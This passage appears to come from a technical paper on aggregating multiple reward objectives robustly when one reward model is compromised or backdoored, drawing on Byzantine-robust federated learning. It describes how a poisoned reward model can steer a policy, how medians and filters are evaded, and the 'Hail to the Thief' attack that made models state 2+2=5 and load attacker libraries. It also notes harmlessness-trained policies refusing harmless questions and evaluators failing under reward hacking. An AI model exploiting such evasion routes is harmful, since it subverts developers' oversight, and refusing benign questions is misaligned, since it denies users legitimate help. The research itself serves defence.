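This *log-sigmoid transformation* makes gains level off. With β = 1, raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies its probability by 10 if the scores are raw, but only by 1.01 if they are transformed. In experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, the sum of transformed scores beat the best weighted sum of raw scores, with the largest margin when the policy had moved far from the reference policy.

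When scores are multiplied, the loss from a low score does not level off, so one factor near zero can rule out any response, however good its other scores are. Suppose the scores in the example are probabilities of being good and we multiply them. A gets 0.504, B 0.216, C 0.405 and T 0.006, so with β = 1 T has a probability of 0.5%. If the honesty model raises its score for T to 1, T's product is still only 0.03 and its probability 2.6%. If it also lowers its score for the others to 0.001, T's probability rises to 95%. A raw score about seven points below the reference is enough to produce a score of 0.001.

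### What normalisation, floors and caps repair

The constant that defeats max-min has no effect here, because Wang and colleagues subtract the reference response's score, which contains the same constant. When they skipped the subtraction and used the log-sigmoid alone, performance was worse than with raw scores.

Normalising each objective within a batch also removes the constant and helps the pointwise minimum a lot. Scores with mean zero can't all be low, so the honesty model can't push every rival below T. Even when honesty promotes T as strongly as possible in the example, T's minimum is −1.39 and each rival's is −0.58. The honesty model can still veto individual responses, though. It can make B win by marking down only A, or make C win by marking down both A and B.

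Normalising rewards within each batch doesn't work for max-min over averages, because it makes every objective's average zero and so none is worst served. Max-min over averages needs a fixed scale. For one data set, Son and colleagues normalised rewards with the mean and standard deviation from the training data. That would remove a constant that a reward model subtracts on every prompt, but not one it subtracts only when a trigger is present.

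A floor limits how much one objective can count against a response. If scores below 0.1 count as 0.1, the attack on the pointwise minimum produces a four-way tie at 0.1. The policy then falls back to the reference policy, which gives T 25%, so the attack obstructs the steering rather than capturing it. A higher floor protects against more targets but erases more information. At 0.5, B, C and T are tied even when no objective is compromised. The floor works better with the log-sigmoid sum. If probabilities below 0.1 count as 0.1, including one objective changes the odds between two responses by a factor of at most 10, and the attack gives T 16% instead of 95%.

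Capping the weights is the most direct fix for adaptive methods. *MATO* (2026), which also reweights objectives during generation, has a parameter that controls how far the weights can move from the ones the user asked for. If scores are clipped, the bound for a weighted sum then applies with the cap in place of the weight. Suppose the honesty model scores T at 1 and the rest at 0, and the other two objectives share the remaining weight equally. At β = 0.1, T's probability is 18% if honesty's weight stays at one third, 39% if it can reach 0.4 and 76% if it can reach 0.5. So the cap has to be tight, which leaves little room to help an objective that really is neglected.

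### Evidence from federated learning

The closest tests with malicious participants come from *federated learning*, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. *Fairis* (2026) describes an attack on FairFed, a method that gives more weight to participants whose measured unfairness is close to that of the whole system. The adversary adjusted its model to close this gap. On one data set, this raised its weight by only 0.016, and it had to give up 79% of the bias it could otherwise have introduced.

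This attack was limited because the adversary had to behave better to gain weight. A max-min rule doesn't impose that limit. It gives more weight to the objective with the lowest score, and an adversary who controls a reward model can make it output low scores without giving anything up.

*Ditto* (2020) warns that methods which give rare participants more weight can easily overfit to corrupted ones. *FedPCA* (2025) attributes this problem to the loss (the training measure of error), which is high both for participants with unusual data and for those with wrong labels. Fair methods therefore gave too much weight to mislabelled data, and adding a robust method to correct this also reduced the weight given to rare data.

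## Medians, trimmed means and filters from distributed learning

Taking the lowest score fails against a compromised objective because a single low score decides the result. A median ignores one extreme score, whether high or low. Medians and related rules have been a standard tool since about 2017 in *distributed training*, of which federated learning is one form. In each round:

1. A server sends the current model to n participants.
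2. Each participant uses its own data to compute an update, which is a long list of numbers that says how to change each parameter.
3. The server combines the updates and changes the model.

Up to f of the participants may be *Byzantine*, meaning they can send anything. The name comes from a 1982 thought experiment about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

To apply these rules to steering, we treat each objective as a participant. If the system combines scores, an objective's update is its list of scores, which is four numbers in the four-response example. If the system combines objectives during training, the update is a gradient, the change to the policy's parameters that would raise that objective's reward fastest. The comparison is imperfect because honest participants in distributed training usually estimate similar updates, whereas updates from uncompromised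 objectives often conflict.

### Four rules

The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of the n numbers in each position of the lists. It therefore needs an honest majority, which means at least three participants when f = 1.

The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* also handles each position separately. It drops the f highest and f lowest numbers and averages the remaining n − 2f. With five participants and f = 1, it averages three numbers. With three participants and f = 1, only the middle number is left, so the rule is the same as the median.

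The *geometric median* treats each list as a point in space and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all n points. It too needs an honest majority. It has no general formula, but a computer can approximate it quickly. *RoPoLL* recommends it for panels of language models that grade answers, partly because it has no settings to tune. In the example, if the honesty model scores T at 1 and the rest at 0, the geometric median gives A 0.74 and T 0.32.

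*Krum* returns one participant's list unchanged. As Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, it adds up each list's distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the list with the smallest total. With three participants and f = 1, n − f − 2 is zero, so every total is zero and the rule can't choose. Krum's original guarantee requires more than 2f + 2 participants, or at least five when f = 1.

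In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) analyse a version that compares each list with one more neighbour and needs only an honest majority. With three objectives, the two lists closest to each other always tie for first place, which an adversary can exploit. The helpfulness and harmlessness lists are 0.68 apart. If the honesty model copies the helpfulness scores but raises T's from 0.3 to 0.95, its list is 0.65 from the helpfulness list, so those two tie. T wins if the tie goes to the honesty model.

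### How close a rule can get to the honest average

Allouah and colleagues measure these rules by how well they estimate the average of the honest inputs. A rule F is *(f, κ)-robust* if, for all inputs x₁, …, xₙ and every group S of n − f participants,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖x_i − x̄_S‖² over i in S),

where x̄_S is the average of the inputs in S. The condition has to hold for every such group because the server doesn't know which participants are honest. In words, the squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest inputs.

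No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f). For three participants and f = 1 this minimum is 1, and a short argument shows why:

1. Suppose two participants send 0 and one sends 1.
2. The two zeros may be the honest inputs. Their variance is 0, so the rule must return exactly 0.
3. But the honest inputs may instead be a 0 and the 1. Their average is 1/2 and their variance is 1/4. The output of 0 has a squared error of 1/4, so κ must be at least 1.

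A κ of 1 allows the result to differ from the average of the honest inputs by up to one standard deviation of those inputs. With only two honest scores, the average is their midpoint and the standard deviation is half the gap between them. The best possible guarantee is therefore that the result lies between the two honest scores.

The median of three achieves this, so no rule has a better worst case by this measure. The general bounds that Allouah and colleagues prove are much looser here, at 16 for the median and 12 for the trimmed mean, although the two rules are identical when n = 3. Adding participants lowers the minimum κ considerably. With nine participants, one of them Byzantine, it is 1/7, which corresponds to an error of about 0.38 standard deviations.

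When the inputs are gradients, disagreement between honest participants leaves an error that further training can't remove. The squared gradient of the honest participants' average loss would be zero at an optimum. Allouah and colleagues prove that it eventually falls to at most 4κG², where G² bounds the variance of the honest gradients. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) show in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that the standard training methods can't avoid an error floor of this order. Averaging each participant's gradients over time removes the error due to random sampling, but not the error due to disagreement.

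Allouah and colleagues tested the rules on recognising handwritten digits, with 17 participants whose data differed greatly. Four were Byzantine and tried five attacks. Accuracy was 98% with no Byzantine participants, and random guessing would give about 10%.

| Rule | Accuracy under the worst attack | The same, with mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 75% |
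| Trimmed mean | 27% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 75% |

In *mixing*, the server first replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, counting itself. This makes the honest updates more alike before the rule combines them. Mixing suits large groups better than small ones. With three objectives, the proven κ after mixing is 8 at best, which is worse than the median's κ of 1 without mixing.

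### The swing vote

Suppose the system gives each response the median of its three scores, and the honesty model is compromised. The other two models score T at 0.3 and 0.1, so its median is at most 0.3. They score A at 0.8 and 0.9, so its median is at least 0.8. T can't win, whatever scores the honesty model gives.

But the honesty model's score can now combine with the helpfulness model's to make B win. If the honesty model scores B at 1 and everything else at 0, B's median is 0.9, the helpfulness model's score, and A's is 0.8. The harmlessness model's score of 0.4 for B has no effect.

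When one of three scores is compromised, the median stays between the two honest ones, and the adversary can choose where. This amounts to clipping the compromised score to the range between the honest scores, which is 0.8 to 0.9 for A and 0.4 to 0.9 for B. A response is certain to lose only if its highest honest score is below some rival's lowest honest score. This rules out T, which is bad on every objective, but B is bad on only one and can still win.

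The table gives the highest probability that each compromised objective can achieve for T and for B at β = 0.1. The mean's figures depend on clipping the scores, but the median's do not.

| Compromised objective | T, mean | T, median | B, mean | B, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 10.7% | 0.1% | 56% | 4% |
| Honesty | 18.4% | 0.6% | 84% | 72% |
| Harmlessness | 26.9% | 1.2% | 94% | 87% |

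Against T, the median is more than 20 times as good as the mean in every row. Against B, it is much better only when the helpfulness model is compromised, because no other objective gives B a high score. The geometric median has the same weakness, giving B 0.87 and A 0.77 when the honesty model promotes B.

The adversary doesn't need extreme scores to do this. If the honesty model repeats the helpfulness model's scores, the median equals the helpfulness score for every response, and B's probability is again 72%. A filter that flags the model that disagrees most with the others would flag the harmlessness model.

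*No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses the median of five language models' scores to judge how harmful medical answers are, overlooks this effect. It states that two adversarial models can't corrupt the verdict because the median of all five scores equals the median of the other three. But if the three reliable scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and the two adversarial scores are both 1, the median of all five is 0.5, not 0.3. The result is only guaranteed to stay within the range of the reliable scores, so if the threshold for action is 0.4, the two adversarial models change the verdict in this example.

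With more participants, the drift is gradual until the adversary controls half of them. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) combined probability estimates from ten agents and made some of the agents report low values so that the system would miss positive cases.

| Adversarial agents out of ten | Cases missed, median | Cases missed, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
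| 0 | 12% | 13% |
| 1 | 15% | 16% |
| 2 | 19% | 22% |
| 3 | 28% | 31% |
| 5 | 93% | 85% |

Three adversarial agents, well short of a majority, more than doubled the misses under both rules. A method that weighted agents by their past accuracy missed 18% with three adversaries. But it needs cases with known answers, and a reward model that misbehaves only when a trigger is present would do well on those.

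### Why weights do not help a median

Developers who care more about some objectives than others might use a *weighted median*, which sorts the scores and takes the one at which the running total of the weights passes one half. If one objective has more than half of the weight, the weighted median is always that objective's score, so an adversary who compromises that objective controls the result completely.

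With three objectives, a weighted median equals the ordinary median whenever every weight is below one half. Any two objectives together have more than half of the weight, so if we add up the weights in order of score, the total always passes one half at the middle score. For example, weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 give the same result as equal weights. Unlike a weighted sum, a weighted median of three scores therefore can't make one objective count slightly more than another.

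### A fixed cap on each vote

The median's guarantee weakens as the honest objectives disagree more. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) propose a different guarantee, *Lipschitz resilience*, in *Robust Sparse Voting*. A voting rule is L-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one voter's scores changes each option's result by at most L, whatever anyone reports. F malicious voters can then move a result by at most F · L, even if they are the majority.

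Neither the mean nor the median provides this guarantee. If only one voter has scored an option, that voter determines its median. This often happens on platforms with more content than honest users could rate. It could also happen in steering if only one objective, such as a reward model that checks computer code, applies to a response.

The *quadratically regularised median* does keep the promise. It returns the number z that minimises

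z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θ_i|,

where θ_i is voter i's score. Each voter pulls z towards their own score with a force of 1, however far away that score is. The first term pulls z back towards zero with a force of z/L. One extra voter adds a force of at most 1, and a shift of L is enough to balance it.

This rule treats zero as the neutral score, so for the example it makes sense to subtract 0.5 from every score first. With L = 0.1 and β = 0.1, a compromised honesty model has these effects:

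| | Mean | Median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, all honest | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| T, honesty model promotes T | 18% | 0.6% | 8% |
| B, all honest | 10% | 4% | 21% |
| B, honesty model promotes B | 84% | 72% | 41% |

The cap makes it much harder to promote B, but T does better than under the ordinary median. The cap also reduces accuracy when every voter is honest, because three voters can push a result at most 3L from neutral, which leaves good and bad responses closer together. B's probability is then twice as high as under the mean.

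A companion rule, the *Lipschitz-robustified mean*, can avoid this loss if there are enough voters. It clips each score to a range around a regularised median, then averages the clipped scores. The range grows with the number of voters. If all scores lie between −Δ and Δ, the rule returns the exact mean once there are at least 8Δ/L voters. In the example, with Δ = 0.5 and L = 0.1, the threshold is 40 voters. To guarantee the exact mean with only three voters, L would have to be about 1.33, which is more than the whole range of the scores.

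### What happened under attack

In *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how well such rules protect the scoring of language-model outputs. In the networks they study, anyone can offer to run a model or score its answers. Five small models scored 2,000 answers from five language models, and the researchers compared the combined scores with a measure of word overlap between the answers and reference texts.

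Even without an attack, the median's scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the reference measure, compared with 0.58 for the mean. The main reason is probably that one of the five scorers was bad, with a correlation of −0.49. Medians did well here, as ensembles did in Coste and colleagues' experiments, because all the scorers were meant to measure the same thing.

The researchers then made four of the five scorers (80%) malicious and drew three at random to score each answer. When malicious scorers marked answers down, the average payment to the models fell by 52% under the mean and 57% under the median. When they marked answers up, payments rose by 39% under the mean and 45% under the median. At least two of any three scorers drawn are malicious, so they determine the median, whereas the mean can still include one honest score. The trimmed mean gave the same figures as the median because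 the two rules are identical with three scores.

Tian and colleagues also tried lowering the weight of scorers far from the consensus, which worked no better than the plain mean. They point out that the consensus used to set the weights itself depends on the weights. Most scorers also stayed close enough to the consensus that their weights rose to the upper limit.

Robust rules offer no protection if the harm is in something they don't compare. In *decentralised GRPO*, several computers write answers to training prompts, share them, and each train on the whole collection. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, made one computer in four malicious. It submitted answers that were correct, and so earned full reward, but also contained something unwanted. The honest computers' 1.5-billion-parameter models soon copied it:

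- Nearly all of their answers contained a planted phrase within about 40 training steps.
- About 90% of the relevant answers stated that 2 and 2 make 5.
- More than half of their programs loaded a software library of the attacker's choice.
- Their answers more than doubled in length when the attacker submitted needlessly long ones.

Taking a median of the rewards would not have stopped this attack, because every computer scored the poisoned answers correctly by the agreed standard. Blagoev and colleagues also reject filtering out answers with unusual rewards, because a model that is just starting to learn a task depends on its few unusually good answers.

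They tested two defences that look at the text itself. The first rejects an answer if any token is not among the current model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. It stopped the planted phrase and the library, but not the false equation, since "5" is a fairly likely token after "2 + 2 =". The second uses a 14-billion-parameter model to judge each answer and sets the reward to zero if it finds anything malicious. It stopped the phrase and the library, and the models unlearned the false equation after about 50 steps. But it rejected a quarter of the good answers in a separate test. Neither defence stopped the needlessly long answers.

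Other recent attacks disguise malicious updates as the ordinary variation between honest participants with different data, as Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues explain. They propose that the server pick an update far from the extremes, add copies of it, and then take a median or trimmed mean. With only three objectives, adding two copies would make the chosen objective's update three of the five values, so the median would always equal it.

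*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) shows that attackers don't need to communicate with each other. Each one shifts its honest update in a harmful direction, by an amount small enough to look normal. The attack got past eight defences in tests on six data sets. Like most attacks in this field, it aims to lower accuracy in general, so it is evidence of displacement and obstruction more than of capture.

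*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) presents an attack that defeats existing robust aggregation rules by changing the direction of the combined update as much as possible. It also presents a defence that divides the participants into separate groups, has each group train its own policy, and lets the policies vote on every action. Under attack, this defence performed about as well as ordinary averaging did without an attack. The proof of its robustness requires the number of malicious participants to stay below a limit, which for continuous actions is half the number of groups.

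### Misjudging the number of Byzantine participants

Trimmed means and Krum require somebody to decide in advance how many Byzantine participants to allow for. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, work out the cost of getting this number wrong. Let f be the true number and f̂ the number that the rule allows for. If f̂ is too low, there are cases in which training diverges, because some of the extreme updates survive the trimming. If f̂ is high enough, κ is at least

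f̂ / (n − f − f̂),

so allowing for more Byzantine participants than there are makes the guarantee worse.

They tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, with 16 participants. The Byzantine participants sent random noise.

| Number allowed for | None Byzantine, similar data | None Byzantine, very different data | Four Byzantine, similar data | Four Byzantine, very different data |
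|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 66% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 78% | 52% | 26% | 11% |
| 4 | 78% | 48% | 76% | 55% |
| 7 | 78% | 43% | 74% | 44% |

Allowing for one too few compromised participants was disastrous. Allowing for too many reduced performance only slightly when the participants had similar data, but by up to 22 percentage points when their data were very different. Objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness are more like the participants with very different data, so allowing for too many compromised objectives could also reduce performance substantially.

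With three objectives, the only choices are the mean, which tolerates no compromised objective, and the median, which tolerates one. If all three are honest, the formula gives the median a κ of at least 1/2. Response C reaches exactly this value, because its scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.77 and a median of 0.9, and the squared difference is half their variance. Even with no compromised objective, this difference is enough to change the winner from A under the mean to C under the median, where C's low helpfulness score no longer counts against it and it wins by 0.9 to 0.8.

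## Telling a compromised objective from an honest one that disagrees

Every rule so far lets a compromised objective have some influence on the result, and that influence can usually grow as the honest objectives disagree more. If the system could identify the compromised objective, it could drop it and combine the rest as usual, but the scores alone don't contain enough information to identify it.

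### Three reports with two explanations

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression*, give a short proof. Three participants each report a number, and a rule has to estimate the mean of the honest reports. The proof assumes that:

- exactly one participant is compromised, and the rule knows this but not which one it is
- honest participants report their values without error, and these values may differ by any amount
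- the compromised participant may report anything
- the rule sees only the three reports.

Suppose the reports are −a, 0 and a.

1. If the third participant is compromised, the honest reports are −a and 0, and the right answer is −a/2.
2. If the first is compromised, the honest reports are 0 and a, and the right answer is a/2.
3. The reports are identical in the two cases, so the rule must give the same output.
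4. The right answers are a apart, so any output is at least a/2 away from one of them.

More data would not help, because the honest reports are already exact. Choosing randomly between outputs would not help either, because the average error would still be at least a/2 in one of the two cases. The median returns 0, which is off by a/2 in both cases, so no rule has a better worst case here.

In the four-response example, A's scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have exactly this form, with a = 0.1. If the harmlessness model is compromised, A's honest mean is 0.75, and if the honesty model is compromised, it is 0.85. Any rule is therefore wrong by at least 0.05 in one of these cases. The error matters because the right winner also depends on which model is compromised:

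| Compromised objective | A, honest mean | B, honest mean | C, honest mean | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 | C |
| Honesty | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.70 | A |
| Harmlessness | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | A and B tie |

The same twelve scores are consistent with all three rows, and with no objective being compromised. T loses in every row, so the ambiguity protects only responses that score well on at least one objective.

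### The same limit in training

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi prove a similar result for distributed training in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020). The server can't tell whether an unusual update comes from an attacker and should be ignored, or comes from an honest participant with unusual data and is especially valuable. Let δ be the fraction of Byzantine participants and ζ² a bound on the variance of the honest participants' gradients. For any training method, there are problems on which the squared gradient norm of the honest participants' average loss stays at or above a constant times δζ², however long training lasts.

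In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) also account for the aggregation rule. They construct two problems with different solutions on which a robust rule can return the same updates, so training must fail to solve at least one of them. The squared gradient is then at least of order κζ², where κ is the rule's robustness coefficient. This matches the upper bound that Allouah and colleagues proved, up to a constant.

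Karimireddy and colleagues also built the *mimic attack*, which sends nothing false. Every Byzantine participant copies the update of one honest participant, which gives that participant's data too much influence. They tested it on handwritten digits with 5 Byzantine participants out of 25. A separate test had no Byzantine participants, but some digits were much rarer than others. In both tests, the participants held very different data.

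| Rule | No attackers, rare digits | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99% | 93% | 93% |
| Krum | 90% | 37% | 53% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80% | 64% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 83% | 79% | 91% |
| Centred clipping | 99% | 92% | 93% |

When participants had similar data, every rule was at least 90% accurate in both tests. When their data differed, the medians and Krum did worse than the mean even without an attacker, because they treated participants with rare digits as outliers. Centred clipping, which limits how far each update can be from a starting guess and then averages the updates, did nearly as well as the mean. It limits every participant's influence without identifying who is honest, although somebody has to choose the limit.

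*Bucketing* averages the updates in small random groups before the rule combines them. This makes the honest inputs more alike, but one Byzantine participant contaminates its whole group. Three objectives in groups of at most two form two groups, one of which is always contaminated, so bucketing can't help.

### When the scores are enough

Suppose at most f of n objectives are compromised. A rule can find the right policy without knowing which objectives are honest if the honest ones have *2f-redundancy*, meaning that any n − 2f of them together have the same best policy as all the honest objectives together. With three objectives and f = 1, n − 2f is 1, so each honest objective alone must have the same best policy as all the honest ones together.

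If the two honest objectives agree on the best policy, the system can find it by looking for a policy that is best for at least two of the three objectives. No other policy can meet this test, because any two objectives include at least one honest one, and the KL penalty ensures that each objective has exactly one best policy.

If it fails, an adversary can recreate the three reports above. Let r₁ and r₂ be the honest scores from objectives 1 and 2. Objective 3, which is compromised, returns 2r₂ − r₁, the reflection of r₁ about r₂. The scores are then equally consistent with objective 1 or objective 3 being compromised, and the two cases require different policies.

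Distinct objectives don't lead to the same policy when each is used alone. At β = 0.1, the best policy for helpfulness alone gives B a 72% probability, the best policy for honesty alone gives C 84%, and the best policy for helpfulness and harmlessness together gives A 74%. If each objective alone led to the same policy, a developer could train on any one of them and wouldn't need the others.

An approximate version allows some disagreement. It requires the best policy of any n − 2f honest objectives to be within a distance ε of the best policy for all the honest ones. For three objectives, the system can then proceed as follows:

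1. For every pair of objectives, find the pair's best policy and measure how far each member's own best policy is from it.
2. Choose the pair for which the larger of these two distances is smallest. The honest pair has no distance above ε, so neither does the chosen pair.
3. The chosen pair includes an honest objective. Its own best policy is within ε of the chosen policy and within ε of the right one.
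4. The chosen policy is therefore within 2ε of the right one.

In the example, the total variation distances are at most 0.23 for honesty and harmlessness, 0.61 for helpfulness and honesty, and 0.62 for helpfulness and harmlessness. Any pair could be the honest one, so ε is 0.62, the largest of the three. The guarantee is then a distance of at most 1.24, which is uninformative because no two policies can be more than 1 apart. If all three objectives were honest, the procedure would still choose honesty and harmlessness, ignore helpfulness, and give C 72%.

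Karimireddy and colleagues avoid their own lower bound in a similar way. If one model can fit every honest participant's data, the honest gradients all shrink to zero during training, so attacks increasingly stand out. They consider this condition realistic for large neural networks. It is realistic when all participants want correct answers to different questions, but not when they disagree about whether to comply with a harmful request, because a network of any size can't both comply and refuse in one answer.

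### How much real objectives disagree

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) measured how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. The responses came from a model trained on neither reward. Two unrelated reward models would agree on 50% of pairs.

| Objectives | Task | Same order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | Assistant, HH-RLHF data | 26% | −0.65 |
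| Harmlessness and helpfulness | Assistant, BeaverTails data | 26% | −0.66 |
| Humour and helpfulness | Assistant, BeaverTails data | 36% | −0.43 |
| Humour and helpfulness | Assistant, HH-RLHF data | 38% | −0.35 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | Summarising Reddit posts | 44% | −0.19 |

The harmlessness and helpfulness models disagreed on about 74% of pairs. If a system added a compromised third objective and took a majority vote on each pair, that objective could decide every pair on which the other two disagreed, or about three quarters of the comparisons. Even on the task with the least conflict, it could decide 56%. These figures come from small reward models on two kinds of task, and other pairs of objectives may conflict less.

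An honest reward model can also look broken when judged by another objective. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. On a standard set of instruction-following comparisons, the helpfulness models picked the better response 96% of the time and the harmlessness models 16%. On comparisons where the worse response looks good but does not follow the instruction, the harmlessness models picked the better response up to 74% of the time and the helpfulness models 23%.

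An accuracy of 16% is lower than the 28% that Rando and Tramèr measured on triggered prompts for a reward model with 5% of its data poisoned. A developer who tested each objective's model on general comparisons and rejected any that scored well below chance would therefore reject some honest ones.

Training one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness data did not remove the conflict. The mixed models got 57% of helpfulness comparisons and 62% of harmlessness comparisons right, counting only those that at least one specialised model got right. These averages are hard to interpret, since guessing at random between two responses would score 50%. The evidence from inside the networks is clearer. Nearly half of the neurons most active for each objective were shared, and copying their activity into a mixed model from a helpfulness model moved its scores in the opposite direction to copying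 it from a harmlessness model.

### Trusted anchors

In *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) argue that hospitals, communities and other groups should train language models jointly without pooling their preference data. They describe distinguishing poisoning from honest disagreement as an unsolved problem. In their example, a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation may send indistinguishable updates.

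They suggest appointing a few trusted participants as *anchors* and rejecting updates that are too large or point in too different a direction. They also suggest testing participants on safe prompts for which the right ordering is known. They think both methods make attacks harder but don't solve the underlying problem. Testing on safe prompts would miss a reward model that misbehaves only when a trigger is present, unless the prompts included the trigger.

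Trusting one objective does not settle which of the others is compromised. For A's scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, helpfulness gives the middle score and was honest in both explanations, so knowing that it is honest leaves the unavoidable error at 0.05. If the trusted objective is instead the honesty objective, which gives the lowest score, the error falls to 0.025.

The direction test has a similar weakness. In the example, with a uniform starting policy, an objective's first update is proportional to its scores minus their average. Jiang and colleagues propose comparing directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. With helpfulness as the anchor, the similarities are:

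| Update | Similarity to helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Harmlessness, honest | 0.38 |
| Honesty, honest | 0.45 |
| Honesty, promoting B | 0.67 |
| Honesty, promoting T | −0.79 |

The test works well only against attacks that hurt the anchor objective. It easily rejects the attack that promotes T, but the attack that promotes B looks more trustworthy than either honest objective because B is the most helpful response. If harmlessness were the anchor instead, the B attack would have a similarity of −0.30 and fail, but an attack promoting C would have a similarity of 0.55 and pass more easily than honest helpfulness does.

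For the longer term, Jiang and colleagues propose assuming that honest preferences lie within a fixed distance of a common starting point and excluding any participant whose preferences are farther away. The test is clear, but somebody must decide in advance how much honest disagreement to allow. With objectives that conflict on 74% of pairs, the limit would have to be generous, and an adversary could do anything an honest objective might do.

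### Several models for each objective

A better approach is to compare only models of the same objective, which should agree. A developer can use three models each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, take the median within each objective, and add the medians with the usual weights. Disagreement between helpfulness and harmlessness then affects only the weighted sum, so there is no need to determine which is right.

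Suppose that one of the three honesty models is compromised, and that honesty has weight w.

1. For a given response, let the two honest copies give scores x and y, with x ≤ y. The median of the three stays between them, whatever the compromised copy reports.
2. The median would also have been between x and y if the third copy had been honest. The compromise therefore changes it by at most y − x.
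3. The weighted sum changes by at most w(y − x).

This bound holds without clipping, and it holds separately for every prompt. A trigger does not weaken it as long as the other two copies don't respond to the trigger.

The bound depends on the gap between two honest copies of the same objective, which should be much smaller than the gap between two different objectives. In the example with equal weights, suppose the honest copies differ by g on every response. The adversary can then change the lead of one response over another by at most 2g/3. It can put C ahead of A only if g is more than 0.05, B only if g is more than 0.25, and T only if g is more than 0.9. With g = 0.1, C may therefore still replace A, but B and T cannot. If β is also 0.1, the adversary can at most double the odds of any response against another.

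To have an unlimited effect, the adversary must now compromise two of the nine models, and both must be copies of the same objective. The breakdown point is therefore 2/9, lower than the 1/3 for a plain sum of three models. But two models are harder to compromise than one, and two chosen at random would belong to the same objective only a quarter of the time. Replication also makes disagreement informative again. If two honesty models score T at 0.20 and 0.22 and the third scores it at 0.9, a difference in values is unlikely to explain the gap.

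The copies need a common scale. Reward models learn scores only up to an added constant, so two honest copies could rank every response identically and still differ by 0.5 throughout, which would give the compromised copy a range of 0.5 in which to place a false score. Subtracting each copy's average over the batch removes this difference. Wu and Shi use a similar correction in distributed training. Suppose two honest participants have the same best value for a parameter, but one has a loss curve three times as steep. At a distance of 0.1 from the best value, their gradients might be 0.1 and 0.3, and a false report between them would become the median. If each divides its gradient by its own steepness before reporting where the best value lies, both report the same value, so no false report can fall between them.

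Two models with the same label may also measure different things. Lee and colleagues found that policies trained to favour harmlessness refused to answer harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yoghurt. The harmlessness model used in training rewarded these refusals, but a second harmlessness model penalised them. A compromised third model could have decided the outcome either way. For replication to work, the developer has to define harmlessness before training the copies.

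### Whether the copies are independent

Three copies are of little use if they make the same mistakes. Coste and colleagues' reward models differed only in their random seeds for fine-tuning, which may not be enough to prevent this. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) summarises the evidence from *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023). Reward models that performed alike on their training data gave sharply different scores once a policy had moved away from that data. Groups of models that had been pre-trained separately worked better than groups that shared a pre-trained model and differed only in fine-tuning. But even these groups did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members shared some faults.

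Correlated errors lower the effective number of copies, as they do for *RoPoLL*'s panels of judges. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean error is

σ² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J.

The variance of the mean of J copies is σ² divided by their effective number, J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.5, three copies count as 1.5, and no number of copies can count as more than 2. The formula applies to a mean and is only a rough guide for a median.

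Afrin and Shihab measured an effective size of about 1.5 independent models for four reward models from three model families. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar models would count as about 1.8 independent ones. They also cite Kohli (2026), who found that nine leading language models from seven families, acting as judges, were worth about two independent votes.

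The figure of 1.5 may be too low. Nobody knows the true quality of the responses, so Afrin and Shihab measured each model's error against the scores of another reward model. They prove that this method can't distinguish noise in the reference scores from an error that all the models share. If four models have independent errors and the reference model is as noisy as each of them, its noise enters every measured error and produces a correlation of 0.5. The four models then appear to count as only 1.6 independent ones.

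Two yardsticks with independent errors would solve this, because comparing each measured error across them cancels the noise. This correction worked in simulations. With real models, two yardsticks from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where steering towards helpfulness or honesty matters most.

We also can't detect a shared error from the scores alone. Model j's score for a response is the true quality q plus an error e_j.

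1. Choose any amount h for each response, as long as h averages zero over responses.
2. Suppose the true quality is really q + h and every model's error is e_j − h.
3. All the scores are exactly the same as before, and so is every measure of disagreement between the models.
4. Nothing computed from the scores can therefore tell which version is true.

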